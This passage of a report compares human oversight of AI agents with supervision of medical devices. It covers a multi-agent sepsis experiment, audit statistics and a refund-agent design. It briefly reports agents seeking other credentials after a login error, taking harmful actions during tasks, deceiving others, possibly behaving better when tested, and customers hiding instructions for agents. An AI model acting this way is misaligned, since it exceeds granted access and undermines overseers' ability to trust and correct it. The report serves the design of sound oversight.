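The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient, and the data made it impossible to meet both. Either a single agent did the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models, then measured the share of sepsis cases the finished software caught.

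Teams did worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average. That brought teams roughly level with single agents. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to 32 points. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent it was personally responsible. With one older model, naming a lead made almost no difference. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, naming a lead helped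 consistently only when the team also had the written specification.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it was missing patients and try to fix it. Differences in those behaviors account for about three-quarters of the safety lead's benefit, but that share is only suggestive because the researchers observed the behaviors rather than assigning them.

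The FDA panel's monitor and the safety lead are most alike in their responsibility and authority. The monitor would have been responsible only for the patient's breathing and would have had the skill to act on a problem. The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could rewrite any part of it. In both cases, everyone else was busy with their own part of the work.

The evidence on attention is much weaker, because the experiment did not compare a lead agent that had other work with one that did not. The lead also ran on the same model as its teammates and may have missed the same errors they did, whereas a nurse and an infusion pump fail in different ways. The study gives good reason to name one responsible overseer, but it does not show how well a human would do the job.

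### Comparing medical devices with agents

The table shows whether each feature of AI agents strengthens or weakens the case for expecting their supervisors to do as well as the staff at Virginia Mason.

| Feature | Sedation and similar devices | AI agents | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One bounded procedure | Often open-ended | Weakens |
| Underlying process | Known physiology with warning signs | Usually no equivalent | Weakens |
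| Time to intervene | Seconds or minutes | Hours, if the system waits | Strengthens |
| Reversibility | Harm can be permanent | Most actions can be undone | Strengthens |
| Scale | One patient at a time | Many runs at once | Weakens |
| Software | Fairly stable | Frequently replaced | Weakens |
| Incident reports | Mandatory for deaths and serious injuries | Mandatory for few incidents | Weakens |
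| Response to being watched | None | Possible | Weakens |

A nurse watching a sedated patient knows what to look for. But an agent that can browse, write code and send messages can fail in more ways than anyone can list, and the harmful step may look routine, as in the invoice example. The medical experience applies better to an agent with one narrow job, because its owner can say in advance what a mistake looks like.

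People often have more time to supervise an AI agent than a medical device. A system can usually hold a bank transfer until a person decides, but a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait. That extra time is lost if the agent acts first and reports later, and people increasingly leave agents alone for long stretches. Requests to Codex for tasks estimated at eight hours or more rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Next Web.

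Reversibility also helps, because a supervisor can fix many mistakes after they happen. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those actions needed approval, a person would approve about 8 in a run of 1,000, which is far more realistic than approving them all. However, an AI model classified each action separately, so the estimate may miss harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

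A person supervising several agents can't watch each one continuously, as a nurse with one patient can. OpenAI reports that people increasingly run multiple Codex tasks in parallel, and Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when needed. One mistake can also spread widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent at the company Lovable that wrote a faulty access check, which let in people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed the flaw, and it went out in more than 170 apps. One benefit of scale is that thousands of agent runs produce evidence much faster than colonoscopies do.

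That evidence goes out of date quickly. Anthropic was offering Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by August its tests covered Opus 5. A company can switch its agent to a new model overnight, which a device maker could not do. In the sepsis experiment, the gap between teams and single agents was about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and 59 points with Mythos Preview, which suggests that a good result with one model is a poor guide to the next.

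Device makers have to report serious injuries, but an ordinary company whose agent deletes a customer's files usually has no duty to report it. Researchers then have to rely on public complaints, which can't be used to calculate an error rate because they leave out the runs that went well.

An infusion pump works the same way whether or not a nurse is in the room, but a language model might behave better when it suspects a test, which would make supervised trials misleading. In *Trilemma* (2026), a simulation in which agents had to balance honesty, confidentiality and getting the job done, 90 of 350 agent transcripts treated the situation, people or data as made up. This suspicion did not change whether the two agents examined for this effect deceived others. That is reassuring for this simulation, but the count misses any agents that were suspicious without saying so.

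On balance, human review makes most sense for the few irreversible actions that a system can pause until someone decides. For open-ended work that runs in parallel, restricting what the agent can access is a better main safeguard.

### Rules for designing supervision

The medical cases suggest five rules for anyone who requires people to supervise agents, though each is open to objection.

The requirement should specify what the supervisor must detect. An instruction such as "Refuse any file that contains customer names" gives a person something to look for, while "Review the agent's work" is too vague, as the participants who checked carefully for the wrong problems showed. Supervisors with a checklist can still act on anything odd they notice, though the list may narrow their attention, which is a drawback if people are most valuable when something unforeseen happens. A company that cannot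 name a single failure its supervisor should catch has no good reason to count that person as a safeguard.

A company should also measure how supervisors respond before it relies on them, which it can do by planting harmless test cases in ordinary work, as Anthropic's vendor did. Staff may resent being tested, and they may become unusually alert if they expect it. The *Looks Fine to Me* results suggest that catching one planted error could sharpen attention for the next task only, so the company should space the tests widely. Extra alertness would inflate the scores, so a low score is strong evidence against relying on the review, but a high score is only moderate evidence for it.

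If a condition is meant to be temporary, someone has to fund the study that could lift it, even if the maker loses interest, as apparently happened with Sedasys. Developers could pay into a fund that hires outside evaluators. This could make small developers pay for evidence that mainly helps large ones, though basing fees on use would partly address that. Some may also object that the public should not subsidize a product's path to looser rules. That objection is weaker if the condition is burdensome, because the public also loses when a useless check stays in place.

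The test for removing a supervision condition must be one that a good system can realistically pass, unlike the zero-miss rule for Sedasys alarms. But any such test will sometimes pass a bad system, and when the harm is irreversible, even one such mistake may be too many. The test should therefore be stricter when an error can do more damage. For an action such as deleting a company's only backup, there may be no practical test strict enough, and the approval requirement should stay.

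Finally, an agent, like Sedasys, should be free to reduce its own activity but not to expand it. Agents do try to expand their reach. Anthropic described one incident in which an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials it could use.

This rule has two weaknesses. An agent that stops partway through a task can do harm, and agents cannot be trusted to stop themselves. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. When asked whether to stop, models that reasoned before answering answered yes in 90–97% of harmful tasks, but agents often took harmful actions while carrying out the task. Software that the agent cannot change therefore has to enforce the limit. Claude Code's auto mode partly does this by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

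### An agent that issues refunds

Refunds are a relatively easy case because the task is narrow and the order record often shows the right answer. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle 1,000 refund requests a day. About 950 are for less than $100, and the agent decides those alone. The other 50 are for $100 to $200, and an employee must approve the agent's decision. Staff handle anything larger without the agent.

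The payment system enforces the basic limits. It returns money only to the original card, never pays back more than the customer spent, and holds each refund for 24 hours so that staff can cancel it. Dissanayake and colleagues planted several defects, including billing code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants fixed it 75% of the time, their best result on any task, but the shop should not depend on an employee to notice that a customer has already been refunded, since software can add up earlier refunds every time.

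The employee should look for problems that the payment system cannot detect. A customer might claim that a parcel never arrived when the courier has a photograph of it on the doorstep, or hide instructions for the agent in a message. The display should therefore show the claim, the courier's record and the customer's earlier refunds together. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment needed 33 seconds per decision with the best display. At that rate, 50 requests would take about 28 minutes and all 1,000 would take more than nine hours.

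Before relying on this review, the shop plants two bad refund requests a day for 50 working days. If the employee refuses 90 of the 100, the true detection rate is probably between 82% and 95%. If the employee refuses only 14, as the testers' results would suggest, the review is nearly worthless. In that case, the shop could have staff decide these refunds themselves before they see the agent's answer, as the doctors did with drug doses in Festor and colleagues' experiment.

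The review can also hurt customers. If the employee refused 14% of legitimate requests, as reviewers using the best display did, the shop would turn away about seven honest customers a day. The shop therefore has a reason to end the review if the agent proves accurate enough. It decides to tolerate an error rate below 2%, or at most about one wrong decision a day on the larger refunds.

To test this, the shop pays an outside auditor to decide 500 of the larger requests without seeing the agent's answers. Collecting the requests takes ten days at 50 a day, and deciding them takes the auditor about 42 hours at five minutes each. The agent passes if it makes at most four errors.

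| True error rate | Chance of passing with up to 4 errors | Chance of passing if no errors are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 89% | 8% |

A rule that allowed no errors, like the one for Sedasys alarms, would fail a good agent more than nine times in ten. The shop's rule passes a good agent most of the time and still fails nearly all agents at the 2% limit. The result applies only to the model tested, so the shop has to bring back the review and repeat the audit whenever it changes models. The shop can manage this every few months but not every week.

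The agent can decline a case or pass it to a person at any time, but it cannot raise its own limits. If automatic refunds reach $30,000 in a day (the usual total is $20,000), the payment system stops them until someone investigates. Customers then have to wait, which is annoying but rarely dangerous. Without that cap, a faulty update that approved every small request could cost the shop up to $95,000 a day.

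Fraudsters will probably learn about the $100 threshold and start asking for $95. No employee sees those requests, so the shop also needs to check a random sample of small refunds during the 24-hour hold and look for addresses that keep coming up.
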